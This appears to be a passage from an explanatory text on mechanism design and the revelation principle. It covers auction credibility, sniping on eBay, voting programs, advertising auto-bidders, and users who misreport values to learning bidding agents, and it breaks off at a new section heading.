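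Among people who scored below roughly 75% to 80% on understanding, about half of all rankings were honest, and a slightly better score made no difference. Above that level, most people were honest in 80% to 100% of rounds. An explanation that people only partly understand may therefore not make them any more honest. But the pattern doesn't prove that understanding causes honesty, because the people who understood might have been honest anyway.

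Describing an advocate's menu to a player is more useful than describing its algorithm. To use an advocate in a second-price auction, Ruth just needs to know that Tomas's bid sets the price, that nothing she says can change it, and that the advocate buys only if the price is below the value she gave.

### Lies that cost almost nothing

The mistakes may matter less than you would expect from how many there are. A student with no chance of a place at a famous hospital loses nothing by leaving it off the list. If the chance is 1% and the post would be worth $30,000 more to the student than the alternative, leaving it off costs $300 on average, and someone who dislikes rejection might accept that loss to avoid it.

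Some of the evidence fits this reading. In Israel, weaker applicants, who were the least likely to get funding, were more likely to rank the funded place wrongly. In Hungary, a reform made waivers much harder to get in some subjects but not in others, and the mistake became more common in the affected subjects. Shorrer and Sóvágó conclude that people make more mistakes when they have less to lose from them.

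Some misreports may not be mistakes. Gonczarowski and colleagues mention theories in which people dislike falling short of their own hopes, and so avoid ranking an option first if they probably won't get it. Such people care about more than the outcome, which breaks another condition of the proof. A built-in advocate that needs their true ranking would make them state the hope they are trying not to have.

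But some Hungarian applicants missed a waiver because they misreported. The waivers went to other students, who were on average from poorer families, so the applicants' loss was partly someone else's gain. The 5% of medical students who misunderstood their incentives also took a risk, even though most of them were lucky, because they did not know in advance which misreports would hurt them.

Even harmless misreports make the lists misleading. Designers like truthful mechanisms partly because the reports show what people want. If students leave out the hospitals they think they can't get into, anyone who reads the lists will underestimate how popular those hospitals are. An advocate that builds its prior from past reports would make the same error.

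A mechanism that isn't truthful requires players to find a good lie, and people seem to be worse at that than at telling the truth. In one laboratory study of school choice, participants failed to reach equilibria that required misreporting, even in simple games with plenty of practice and feedback. They were honest about as often when honesty was only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium as when it was a dominant strategy.

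## Can players trust the advocate?

Even if Ruth understands why honesty is best, she may hesitate to tell a built-in advocate what the painting is worth to her. A private advocate's maker may have its own interests, but a built-in advocate belongs to the seller, who wants her to pay more. The proof assumes the seller follows the announced rules after seeing the reports, but a seller can often make more money by breaking them. In a second-price auction with sealed bids of $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. If the seller claims the losing bid was $99, the winner pays $39 more and can't tell that the seller lied.

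A seller can misuse real bids even without inventing fake ones. Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, in *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design*, imagine a customer who bids $1,000 with an auctioneer called eSleaze.com and wins for $600. The next day the auctioneer offers a second unit of the same product at a minimum price of $999. The auctioneer followed the rules of the first auction, but used the customer's honest bid to set a higher price in the second.

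Such worries may explain why second-price auctions are uncommon. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, blame the fear of cheating and, even more, bidders' reasons for not revealing their true values. For example, a builder may not want clients and suppliers to learn the lowest price at which it would take a job. Stamp dealers did hold these auctions by post. In an account that Lucking Reiley published, a Connecticut auctioneer recalled an elderly customer who trusted the firm and sent in high bids. The auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

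### Cheating that no bidder can detect

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, work out when a seller would follow the rules without anyone enforcing them. In their model, the auctioneer speaks to each bidder separately, and each bidder sees only what the auctioneer told them, whether they won and what they paid. A deviation from the rules is **safe** if what each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction where the other bidders had different values. A mechanism is **credible** if no safe deviation is better for the auctioneer than following the rules.

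Charging $99 is a safe deviation, because an honest auctioneer would charge $99 if the losing bid were $99. A middleman who earns a 10% commission for passing a seller's price on to a buyer can also deviate safely, by quoting the buyer a higher price and keeping the difference.

Many auctions work much like one run by telephone. Bidders at the big auction houses often use secret signals or bid from elsewhere, and Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids, known as chandelier bids. If all the bidders announced their bids aloud at the same moment, the auctioneer could not misrepresent them. Akbarpour and Li also show that cheating gets harder if groups of bidders share what they know afterwards.

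Their main result is about auctions that charge only the winner and earn the seller as much as possible from bidders with the same prior. Such an auction can have any two of the properties in this table, but not all three.

| Auction, with the best minimum price | Each bidder sends one sealed message | Bidders have a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
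| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

In the first-price auction, Ruth pays what she bid, so the seller can't raise her price by lying about Tomas's bid. But she can have a dominant strategy only if her price depends on other people's reports, and a seller who already holds all the reports can then raise her price by misstating someone else's. Akbarpour and Li object that direct mechanisms "reveal too much".

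An ascending auction avoids this because the seller never learns the winner's value. Suppose the price starts at $50, the best minimum for the painting, and Tomas drops out at $60. The seller could tell Ruth over the telephone that Tomas is still bidding, but knows only that her value is between $60 and $100, so she stays in at a price of *p* with probability (100 − *p*)/40. The seller then earns *p*(100 − *p*)/40 on average, which is $59.48 at a price of $61 and $52.50 at $70. Stopping at $60 earns $60 for certain. In a second-price auction, the seller would have seen Ruth's bid of $80 and could have charged her $79 at no risk.

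Akbarpour and Li's general argument starts from the fact that Ruth does best by staying in until the price reaches her value, even if the seller cheats in some undetectable way. So if such cheating raised revenue, the seller could announce it as the rules, and bidders would behave as before. The new auction would then raise more revenue than the original, which is a contradiction because the original already raises the most possible.

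The argument works only if the auction was already the best possible for the seller. With no minimum price, if Tomas dropped out at $20, the seller could invent bids up to $50 and earn $31.25 on average instead of $20. The seller must also have the same expectations about what each bidder would pay. A seller who thought Ruth was probably richer than Tomas would gain by raising her price separately. In that case, the credible format is an ascending auction whose published rules let one bidder's price rise faster than another's.

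So Ruth has a reason to do her own bidding. Advocates that bid in an ascending auction need to know everyone's limit at the start, which turns it into a second-price auction and makes it no longer credible. Advocates in a first-price auction don't cause this problem. If Ruth reports $80 to an advocate that bids half of each reported value, she knows she will pay either $40 or nothing, and can check the bill herself. But honesty is then only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, so she instead has to trust that the prior is correct and that Tomas reports honestly.

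Online advertising has faced this choice. An ad auction has to finish in milliseconds, while the page loads, so there is no time for a rising price. In 2017, a trade newsletter quoted by Akbarpour and Li reported that some firms running second-price auctions were raising the minimum price after the bids came in. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, say that the demand for transparency led major ad exchanges to switch to first-price auctions, even though bidders then have to work out how far below their true value to bid.

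*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller has private information about her own costs, the most profitable first-price auction is no longer credible, though an ascending auction can still be.

### A designer who can't bind next year's self

Some designers keep every promise they make but can't make promises about later periods. Suppose a landlord lets a garden plot one year at a time. Ruth wants it for two years and values it at either $100 or $60 a year. The landlord thinks there is a 90% chance that she values it at $100. If he could fix the price for both years, he would charge $100 each year and earn $180 on average.

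Since he can't, he asks Ruth for her value. If she says "$100", she gets the plot this year for $100, and if she says "$60", it stays empty until next year. If she always told the truth, the landlord would be sure after hearing "$60" that the plot was worth $60 to her, and would charge her $60 next year. But then Ruth should say "$60" even if she values the plot at $100. She gives up nothing this year, because she would have paid the full $100, and she saves $40 next year.

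In equilibrium, if Ruth values the plot at $100, she lies one time in six. Of 100 tenants like Ruth, 90 value it at $100, and 15 of those say "$60", as do the 10 who really value it at $60. So when the landlord hears "$60", there is a 60% chance it is a lie, and he expects to earn $60 next year whether he charges $60 or $100. If he charges $100, the liars gain nothing, so Ruth does equally well by lying or telling the truth. The landlord earns $165 on average. To keep her honest every time, he would have to charge her only $60 this year when she says "$100", and his average would fall to $150.

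Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved that with one player, the designer can use a direct mechanism in which honesty is one of the player's best choices, even if the designer cannot fully commit to how the player's report will be used. However, the player may not always choose to be honest.

With several players, even this weaker principle fails. *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2000) gives a counterexample with two players, only one of whom has private information. In a version set in a greenhouse, the two players are Jack and Jill, who both work there. Jack knows whether the plants need cool or warm air, which are equally likely. The owner wants 18 degrees if they need cool air and 22 if they need warm air. Jack wants 19 in the first case and 21 in the second, and Jill always wants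 20. The owner and Jack each lose, in dollars, the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they want, and Jill loses ten times the square. The owner can't promise anything, and sets whatever temperature seems best after hearing from Jack.

If Jack can say only "cool" or "warm", there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either he is honest, or his answers mean nothing and the owner picks 20 degrees. If he can also say "no comment", he can give the honest answer half the time and decline the other half. When he declines, the owner still thinks "cool" and "warm" are equally likely to be true and picks 20. Jack doesn't mind which he says, because 18 and 20 are both one degree from 19.

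| Jack's answers | Owner's average loss | Jack's | Jill's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | $0 | $1 | $40 |
| Meaningless | $4 | $1 | $0 |
| Honest or "no comment" | $2 | $1 | $20 |

Each of the first two rows is worse than the third for at least one player, so a direct mechanism, which allows only two answers, can't match the third row.

The example is somewhat fragile. Jill could pay the owner $3 in advance to accept meaningless answers, and both would be better off than in the third row. A public coin toss between the first two rows would also give the same averages as the third. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, prove that payments in advance always make the principle hold if only one player has private information and everyone values money in the same simple way.

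They also show that it fails, and can't be repaired, once two players have private information. In their example, the second player is honest only if the designer is sometimes unsure about the first. The first must therefore hide something, but hiding also reduces the players' gains, and hiding the right amount requires three possible answers. The three players then gain an average total of 1.625. Every equilibrium with two answers each gives them less, so neither payments nor a coin toss can make up the difference.

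### An advocate that keeps secrets

For a single player, the principle can be restored if the advocate withholds some of what it hears. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2004) lets the designer use devices that pass on a player's message imperfectly. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) then shows that such a device has to pass on a belief about the player's type.

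In the garden plot example, Ruth types her value into a device that the landlord can't look inside. If she enters $60, she gets no plot this year, and the landlord sees the message "60%". If she enters $100, then five times out of six she gets the plot for $100 and the landlord sees "100%". Otherwise she gets no plot and he sees "60%". The percentage accurately gives the chance that the plot is worth $100 to her. The outcome is the same as before, but Ruth can now be honest every time, because the device sometimes treats a $100 entry as $60 for her.

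This advocate does the same job as the one in the original proof, but also controls how much the designer learns. Doval and Skreta prove that the two sides can use devices like this to reach any equilibrium they could reach with any other mechanisms, over any number of periods. Unlike the ordinary theorem, theirs requires that next year's landlord want to follow the plan, given the percentage he saw. Using these devices, they found that a seller of a durable good may earn more by rationing it than by posting a price, contrary to an earlier result for a narrower set of mechanisms.

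All of this depends on the landlord never seeing what Ruth typed. In the model he can't, and he learns nothing useful by asking her later what she said. A real landlord who owned the device would be tempted to look.

### Several designers at once

When Ruth deals with several sellers, no single advocate plays the whole game for her. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp for $60, and each lamp costs them $20. One promises to drop its price to $20 if customers say the other charges less than $60. The other then has little to gain by undercutting it, so both can keep charging $60.

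A direct mechanism that asks customers only what a lamp is worth to them can't copy this rule, because the rule depends on the rival's terms, which customers also know. Asking for those terms too leads to a regress, since they may depend on what customers say about the first shop's terms, which depend on what customers say about the rival's, and so on. Epstein and Peters dealt with this regress in 1999 by constructing a set of mechanisms rich enough to take account of one another. Competing sellers who choose only from this set can still reach any equilibrium outcome they could reach without that restriction.

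The set is hard to work with, and later research showed that competition of this kind rules out very few outcomes. In 2010 Takuro Yamashita studied sellers who ask their customers which direct mechanism to use. With three or more customers, a seller can ignore one who disagrees with the rest, so no customer gains by lying alone. Sellers can then sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than a certain minimum.

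Both results assume that a seller tells every customer the same thing about how its mechanism works. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* and find that it matters. A seller who privately explains its rules to one customer can align that customer's interests with its own. The customer then refuses to join the others in punishing the seller, and outcomes that relied on the punishment can no longer be sustained.

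Private messages also make new outcomes possible. Suppose a manufacturer tosses a coin to choose between a large and a small output, then sends each of two retailers a 0 or a 1. The digits match if the output is large and differ if it is small. Each retailer is equally likely to get a 0 or a 1 in both cases, so neither can tell the output from its own digit. If both retailers pass their digits to a second manufacturer, the second manufacturer can work out the first's output and adjust its own. Attar and colleagues suggest that firms could use the retailers they share to collude in this way without an explicit agreement.

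They also prove a new revelation principle for these settings, provided there are at least two customers. Each seller asks customers for an **extended type**, which is their ordinary type plus whatever the other sellers have privately told them. Honest answers are an equilibrium, and one round of messages is enough. An advocate at one auction house would therefore need to hear everything the other houses had told Ruth in confidence.

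### Locked boxes and scrambled programs

badger suggested cryptography as a remedy for distrust of the operator. Ferreira and Weinberg use it to build an auction that takes two rounds, makes honesty best and leaves the seller no profitable way to cheat. In the first round each bidder sends a **commitment**, which works like a locked box. Nobody else can read the bid inside, and the bidder can't change it. The seller forwards all the boxes to all the bidders. In the second round the bidders open their boxes, and the seller passes on the contents and applies the second-price rule with the best minimum price.

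The seller can still slip in boxes from fake bidders. If the seller had to open them all, this would only raise the minimum price before anyone had seen a bid, which wouldn't help because the minimum is already at its best level. The danger is that the seller can leave some shut. The seller could prepare a fake bid for every whole dollar from $51 to $100, wait until Ruth opened her box and showed $80, and then open only the fakes up to $79.

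In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, anyone who leaves a box shut pays a fine to the winner. For the painting, which is worth at most $100 to anyone, a $100 fine is enough, because one shut box costs the seller as much as the sale could bring in. Without an upper limit on values, whether a fine works depends on the prior. A large enough fine works if very high values are rare enough, and nearly works if they are somewhat more common. For some priors with still more high values, the auction isn't credible even with a single bidder.

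The fine applies to honest bidders too, so Ruth would owe it if she lost her internet connection between the rounds. The locks also have to prevent tampering. In one standard scheme, anyone can change the amount in a box by a fixed sum without opening it, so the seller could submit a bid one dollar below Ruth's without knowing hers. Adding digital signatures prevents this.

This auction stops the seller from lying about the bids, but everyone eventually sees them, and nothing prevents the seller from setting a minimum of $79 the next day. The system that Naor and colleagues designed in 1999 keeps the bids secret permanently. It adds a second organisation, such as a bank, called the auction issuer. Bidders send encrypted bids to the auctioneer, who sends parts of them to the issuer. The issuer writes a scrambled program that computes the result and turns those parts into scrambled inputs.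 The auctioneer then runs the program on these inputs. In a second-price auction, the auctioneer learns who won and the price, but not the winning bid or who came second, and the bidders can check that the result is right. The computation took a few seconds on a computer of the time.

Juels and Szydlo (2002), in *A Two-Server, Sealed-Bid Auction Protocol*, describe a flaw in the design that let one of the two organisations change bids almost at will without anyone noticing, and propose a repair. Others have since built prototypes, including one by the research project *Secure Computing, Economy, and Trust* for auctions with many buyers and sellers. In that system, several computers jointly work out the result, and tests suggested that the approach is practical.

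The same tools could supply the landlord's device, since Naor and colleagues' system controls exactly what the auctioneer learns and could in principle show a landlord only the percentage. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) investigates how far a designer can instead keep its own rules secret while still binding itself to them. The player would receive something like a sequence of numbers rather than a description of the mechanism, and would still need some assurance that honesty was in their interest.

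In Naor and colleagues' system, bids stay private only if the auctioneer and the issuer don't collude. If they do, they can read every bid, and Ruth has no way to find out. Naor and colleagues argue that she already places more trust than this in her bank, her credit card company and whoever wrote her software.

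## How have real advocates fared?

By 1999, eBay had built a simple advocate into its auctions. A bidder typed in the most they would pay, and the site bid for them. Roth and Ockenfels explain in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* that the site entered a bid one increment above the next-highest bidder's and raised it only when somebody else went higher. If Ruth entered $80, Tomas entered $60 and the increment was $1, Ruth won at $61.

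On eBay, the user reports a single maximum bid, and the advocate decides only how much of it to use. Since the winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum, reporting one's true maximum should be the best strategy, as in any second-price auction. eBay advised people to enter that maximum once, early on, and leave the rest to the system. Many bidders, especially experienced ones, instead waited until the closing seconds to bid, a practice known as sniping.

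### Why people snipe

Roth and Ockenfels collected data on 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000, with 2,279 bidders. Half the auctions were on eBay and half on Amazon, with each site's auctions split evenly between computers and antiques. The main difference between the sites was that eBay auctions stopped at a fixed time, whereas Amazon extended an auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

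| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders who made their last bid in the final hour | 20% | 7% |
| Computer auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the last minute (of 240) | 89 | 1 |

On eBay, people with more ratings from other users, a rough sign of experience, bid later than beginners. On Amazon they bid earlier, though that pattern was weaker. So people seem to learn to snipe where the closing rule rewards it.

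Bidding in the last seconds, or sniping, helps against rivals who don't understand the advocate. Suppose Tomas treats eBay like a live auction, bidding $20 and raising his bid whenever he is outbid, up to $60. If Ruth enters $80 early, he climbs to $60 and she pays $61. If she enters it with five seconds left, he has no time to respond and she pays $21. If the item were worth $90 to him, she would win only by bidding late. Sniping also protects her from a dishonest seller who uses a second account to push up her price.

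Sniping can increase a bidder's gain even when everyone understands the rules, because late bids sometimes fail to get through. *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) models auctions with this risk. Suppose Ruth values the item at $80 and Tomas at $60, each late bid has a 10% chance of failing, the bidding starts at zero and the increments are negligible. If both bid their values early, Ruth gains $20 and Tomas gains nothing. If both wait, Ruth has a 9% chance of getting the item for nothing because only her bid arrives, and an 81% chance of gaining $20 because both bids arrive. Her average gain is $23.40 and Tomas's is $5.40, while the seller's average revenue falls from $60 to $48.60. Neither will bid early if the other would immediately respond with an early bid.

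Antiques experts have another reason not to bid early. Other bidders take a known expert's early bid as a sign that a piece is genuine, and one expert complained that such a bid authenticates the item for free.

Roth and Ockenfels also sent questions to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction, and about a fifth replied. Of these, 91% said they usually planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. Fewer than 10% seemed unaware that the site would bid for them. The median respondent said 10% of their late bids had failed because the auction closed first, so they risked missing the auction to keep their maximum bid from the advocate until the end.

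Buyers and sellers chose which site to use, so the comparison might partly reflect different kinds of people. But Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, found in the laboratory that changing the ending rule alone produced the difference.

Some eBay bidders used a second advocate, eSnipe, to place their bids with the first, eBay's own proxy bidding system. eSnipe took a user's maximum and entered it a few seconds before the auction closed. It was a private advocate, since eBay's rules stayed the same. Users had good reason to tell it their true maximum because nobody had time to react to the bid. In September 2000, 4.5% of its bids failed to get through.

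In the proof of the revelation principle, players report without seeing one another's reports. eBay's built-in advocate bids honestly and competently, but too early. It starts as soon as a bidder enters a maximum, and rivals can then see from the price that somebody is interested.

### A program that votes for you

In the 1990s, Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron designed an advocate that decides a whole ballot. Cranor's *Declared-Strategy Voting* uses the 1992 American presidential election as an example. Supporters of the independent candidate Ross Perot could vote for him and probably waste their vote, or vote for their second choice and hide what they really wanted. Under declared-strategy voting, they would rate each candidate on a numeric scale, and a program built into the election would cast the most useful vote for each person, given everyone else's ratings. Perot would get their votes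 if he had a real chance, and otherwise some of those votes might go to a second choice. In *Computer scientists want to go out to dinner*, a demonstration from Washington University in St. Louis, nine diners rated ten cuisines. Over 50 mock elections of four rounds each, Indian food got 597 of the 1,800 votes and Thai food got 453.

In the proof, Tomas's advocate chooses its move from his report alone, but here the program that votes for him also reacts to Ruth's ratings. She can therefore change his vote as well as her own by changing her ratings. Honesty may still be the best strategy, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

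An advocate does work when a group has to agree on a number. In *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, LeGrand, Roden and Cytron take three players whose ideal figures are 25%, 40% and 70%. Averaging their honest answers gives 45%, but the third player can raise that to 55% by claiming to want 100%. An advocate can exaggerate for everyone by entering 0% for the first player, 20% for the second and 100% for the third, which averages 40%. The second player gets exactly the figure they wanted, and the other two entries can't go any further in the direction those players want. If the first player claims to want 0%, nothing changes, because the advocate has already entered 0%.

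LeGrand proved that no player can bring the result closer to their ideal by lying, provided each player prefers results closer to their ideal. The result is often the middle ideal, like the housemates' thermostat setting, but not always. For example, ideals of 10%, 20% and 90% lead to entries of 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 33%.

Gibbard's theorem still applies when there are three or more candidates who can't be placed along a line. The program may save Perot's supporters from having to calculate how to vote, but unless the system is trivial or uses chance, some voters will sometimes gain by giving it false ratings. Cranor and Cytron suggested adding some randomness to make this kind of manipulation harder.

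### Advertisers who state a target

Automatic bidders in online advertising decide more than a vote or a single price. Whenever someone searches for shoes, for example, an auction determines whose advertisement appears. Advertisers used to set a bid for each group of search terms. Now many state a goal and some limits, and an agent turns these into a bid for every search. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of the subject by Google researchers. The advertiser might give a daily budget, a target for the average cost of each sale, or a target for sales revenue per dollar spent. Google's help page *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of a shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for each dollar of advertising and so sets a target of 500%.

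These agents fall between built-in and private advocates. Like a private advocate, each one works towards its own client's target in an auction whose rules stay the same. But the platform usually supplies the agent. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, point out that the platform may also predict what each advertisement is worth to the advertiser and write the auction's rules.

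An agent with a target has a reason to bid more than an advertisement is worth, even in a second-price auction. Suppose Ruth sells flowers online and will pay up to $10 per order on average. Two searches would each bring her one order, and the highest rival bids on them are $4 and $14. If her agent bids $10 on each, she gets one order for $4. If it bids $15 on each, she gets two orders for $18, an average of $9, which is within her target. But the second order cost $14, and an agent maximising profit would have refused it if each order was worth $10.

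The usual argument for bidding one's value assumes that the bidder wants the largest gap between value and price. Ruth's agent instead maximises orders and treats money only as a limit. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this suits advertisers who care most about clicks or sales and find it hard to put a money value on each.

Working out the bids is fairly simple if the rivals' bids are fixed. In a second-price auction, Ruth's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so the agent is in effect choosing from a list of prices. It can bid the same multiple of every predicted value, and raise that multiple until she reaches her target or budget.

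The agent can find the right multiplier without a prior. Suppose Ruth has $100 to spend over 1,000 auctions, or 10 cents per auction. Her agent lowers its later bids slightly after an auction that costs her more than 10 cents, and raises them, up to her full value, after one that costs less or that it loses. Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur showed that, for an advertiser who maximises profit within a budget, the total shortfall against the best bids in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so the guaranteed limit on the shortfall per auction halves when the number of auctions quadruples. Their result assumes that values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, which is doubtful when rivals also use agents that adjust.

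### When misstating a budget pays

In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023), Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth ask whether advertisers should tell these agents the truth. In their example, two advertisers, here called Ruth and Tomas, compete for four searches in second-price auctions. Ruth has a budget of $20 and Tomas has $49, and each wants to get as much value as possible within that budget.

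| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ruth | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to Tomas | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

If both state their true budgets, the agents can reach an equilibrium in which Ruth's agent bids 70% of each value and Tomas's bids 91%. Ruth wins searches 1 and 2, worth $42.10 to her, and pays $19.11. Tomas wins the other two for $35. Neither agent can afford another search, because adding search 3 would raise Ruth's bill to $41.86 and adding search 2 would raise Tomas's to $63.

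Now suppose Ruth tells her agent that her budget is $10. In one equilibrium, her agent then bids her full values and Tomas's agent bids about 22% of his. Ruth wins searches 1, 2 and 3, worth $72.10, for exactly $10. She gets more this way than by reporting her true, larger budget.

This works because Tomas's losing bids set Ruth's prices. Ruth's agent bids $30 on search 3 and $20 on search 4. Winning both would cost Tomas $50, a dollar more than he has, so his agent takes only search 4. How much his agent bids on the searches it loses makes no difference to him, and in this equilibrium it bids very little. Li and Tang trace most of the trouble with second-price auctions in these markets to the runner-up setting a price that only the winner pays.

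An auction passes the strict test set by Alimohammadi and colleagues only if an advertiser who reports honestly does at least as well in the worst equilibrium as they would in the best equilibrium after any lie. Second-price auctions fail, whether advertisers report budgets or cost targets. First-price auctions fail too, as does any auction that would be truthful for profit-maximisers, treats bidders alike, and gives the same result when all bids rise in proportion. With two advertisers, the incentive to lie disappears if they value the searches in sufficiently similar ways, so strong competition for every search should make honesty safer.

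The test is arguably too hard, because Ruth's better equilibrium also exists when she states her true budget of $20. Her agent can win the same three searches for $10 and still can't afford search 4, which would take the bill to $31.74. Her lie only removes another equilibrium, in which she would have spent $19.11.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, propose that a cautious advertiser compare the worst equilibrium after an honest report with the worst after a lie, and that an optimistic one compare the best with the best. They show that in second-price auctions, an honest report does at least as well as a lie in both comparisons when advertisers state a target cost per sale and the agents may bid whatever they like on each search. If each agent has to use a single multiplier for all searches, they prove this for two advertisers.

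Their proof for the cautious advertiser starts from Ruth's worst equilibrium when she is honest and constructs another for when she states a lower target. The searches she was losing stay with the same winners. Each search she was winning goes to whoever has the highest value for it multiplied by their stated target, which may still be Ruth. Every winner then bids an enormous amount, so nobody can take a search from anyone else. The winners don't pay their own bids, and they all still meet their targets. Ruth wins no new searches, so lying has an equilibrium at least as bad for her as the worst one under honesty.

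The result applies to cost targets, not budgets, and only to lies that make the target stricter, since a looser target could lead the agent to spend more than the advertiser wants. The enormous bids are also hard to take as a forecast, because they show that a bad equilibrium exists after the lie, not that the agents would reach it.

An actual advertiser starts from one equilibrium, changes her target and sees where the market goes, rather than choosing between sets of equilibria. Li and Tang followed this process and found that an advertiser who demands a higher return can end up with more revenue once the other agents have adjusted. They also found that small changes in the inputs can cause large swings in what advertisers get, and that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, like the maze problem. An advertiser would therefore struggle to predict whether a particular lie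 would help her, and this difficulty may do more than the auction's rules to keep advertisers honest.

First-price auctions do better if each agent must use one multiplier for all its bids. Li and Tang find them largely free of these problems, and Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that honest reports are then best, even by their own strict test. But a single multiplier isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the rule by splitting one campaign into several with different limits. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and part of its AdSense business in 2021, but kept second-price rules for search and shopping.

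Advertisers can also change what they report because they distrust the platform. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite work by Mehta and Perlroth on an advertiser who wants profit but fears that the auctioneer will change the rules after seeing the bids. This advertiser may do better by giving the agent a target, even though a target doesn't describe their goal.

### Lying to an agent that learns

Some agents learn to bid entirely from experience. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study two users who repeatedly compete for the same kind of item. Each user tells an agent once what the item is worth, and the agent does all the bidding. An agent's **regret** is how much more it would have earned by making the same bid every time, chosen as the best in hindsight. A regret-minimising agent drives its average regret per auction towards zero.

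In a standard method, the agent gives every possible bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction, it increases the weights of bids that would have earned more. It never bids above the value its user reported.

In one simulation of second-price auctions, the item was worth $1 to one user and 50 cents to the other, after scaling the paper's units to dollars. If both users' agents had bid the reported values, the first user would have won every time and paid 50 cents. In the simulation, that user won almost every time but paid only about 27 cents on average.

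At the start, both agents bid more or less at random. Ruth's agent soon learns that bids below 50 cents sometimes lose, and stops making them. Its remaining bids, from 51 cents to $1, all earn the same amount because Tomas's bid sets the price, so it keeps choosing among them at random. Tomas's agent now loses whatever it bids, so every bid earns nothing and its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding anywhere from nothing to 50 cents, with a slight preference for the higher bids that won a few early auctions, and never learns that bidding 50 cents is a dominant strategy for Tomas.

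Now suppose the item is really worth 40 cents to Ruth. If she tells her agent so, she always loses to Tomas. If she tells her agent that it is worth $1, the agent wins nearly every auction at about 27 cents, and she gains about 13 cents each time.

| | Ruth reports 40 cents | Ruth reports $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, learning agents | loses, gains nothing | pays about 27 cents, gains about 13 |
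| Second-price, agents that bid the reported value | loses, gains nothing | pays 50 cents, loses 10 |
| First-price, learning agents | loses, gains nothing | pays about 50 cents, loses about 10 |

A bigger exaggeration works better because it keeps Tomas's agent from learning to bid high. If Ruth reports $5, her agent hardly ever bids below 50 cents, even at the start, so Tomas's agent wins almost nothing and its bids stay evenly spread, averaging about 25 cents. If she reports 60 cents, most of her agent's early bids are below 50 cents, so Tomas's agent wins often and learns to bid high before hers learns to beat it.

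Exaggerating is risky for Ruth because she pays about half of whatever Tomas reports. If he reported 90 cents, she would pay about 45 cents for something worth 40 to her. She gains from a large exaggeration only if his report is less than twice her true value. Tomas loses anyway, so he has no strong reason to report any particular number. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore find many equilibria among the users and no good way to predict which one they would reach or how much the seller would earn.

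In a first-price auction, a losing agent can learn that it should bid more. If Ruth's agent wins at 30 cents, Tomas's agent finds that a slightly higher bid would win at a profit, so it raises its bids. Ruth's agent does the same, until the price is near 50 cents and Tomas can no longer profit by winning. Her agent has no reason to bid much more than that. The user with the higher reported value wins and pays roughly what the other reported, as in a second-price auction where both agents bid honestly. Ruth's report therefore affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she should report truthfully.

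The two formats therefore switch roles when people report to agents of this kind. Honesty is the better strategy in the first-price auction and can be a mistake in the second-price one.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove their first-price result for agents that rarely repeat bids that have done badly, and only when their pattern of bidding settles down. Their simulations suggest that the second condition may be unnecessary for the standard method. Low regret alone does not guarantee the result. Suppose two agents each value the item at $1 and always bid the same amount as each other, which is 0, 46, 64 or 73 cents with equal probability. If each wins half the ties, each earns about 27.1 cents per auction. No fixed bid would earn more than about 27 cents, so neither agent has any regret, yet the seller gets less than 46 cents on average.

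Honesty is also not always the best strategy when a first-price auction sells more than one item. In another set of simulations, two users compete for two advertising slots, and the lower slot gets half as many clicks. Each click is worth $1 to both users. In the equilibrium that Kolumbus and Nisan find, one user reports an enormous value and the other reports about 54 cents. Together the users keep 89% of the total value. The seller gets the other 11%, compared with 31% when both users are honest. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

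Kolumbus and Nisan's examples have only two bidders, whose values never change. They expect the seller to lose less when there are many advertisers whose values differ from one auction to the next, though they aren't sure the loss would be small. Earlier research found that agents do learn to bid their values in second-price auctions if they all first bid at random for long enough, but a user who picks a better agent can't make her rival pick one too. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), a companion paper, extends the analysis to games in general and finds that users may have reason to mislead their agents even in games with a strictly dominant strategy.

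### Agents that shop and bargain

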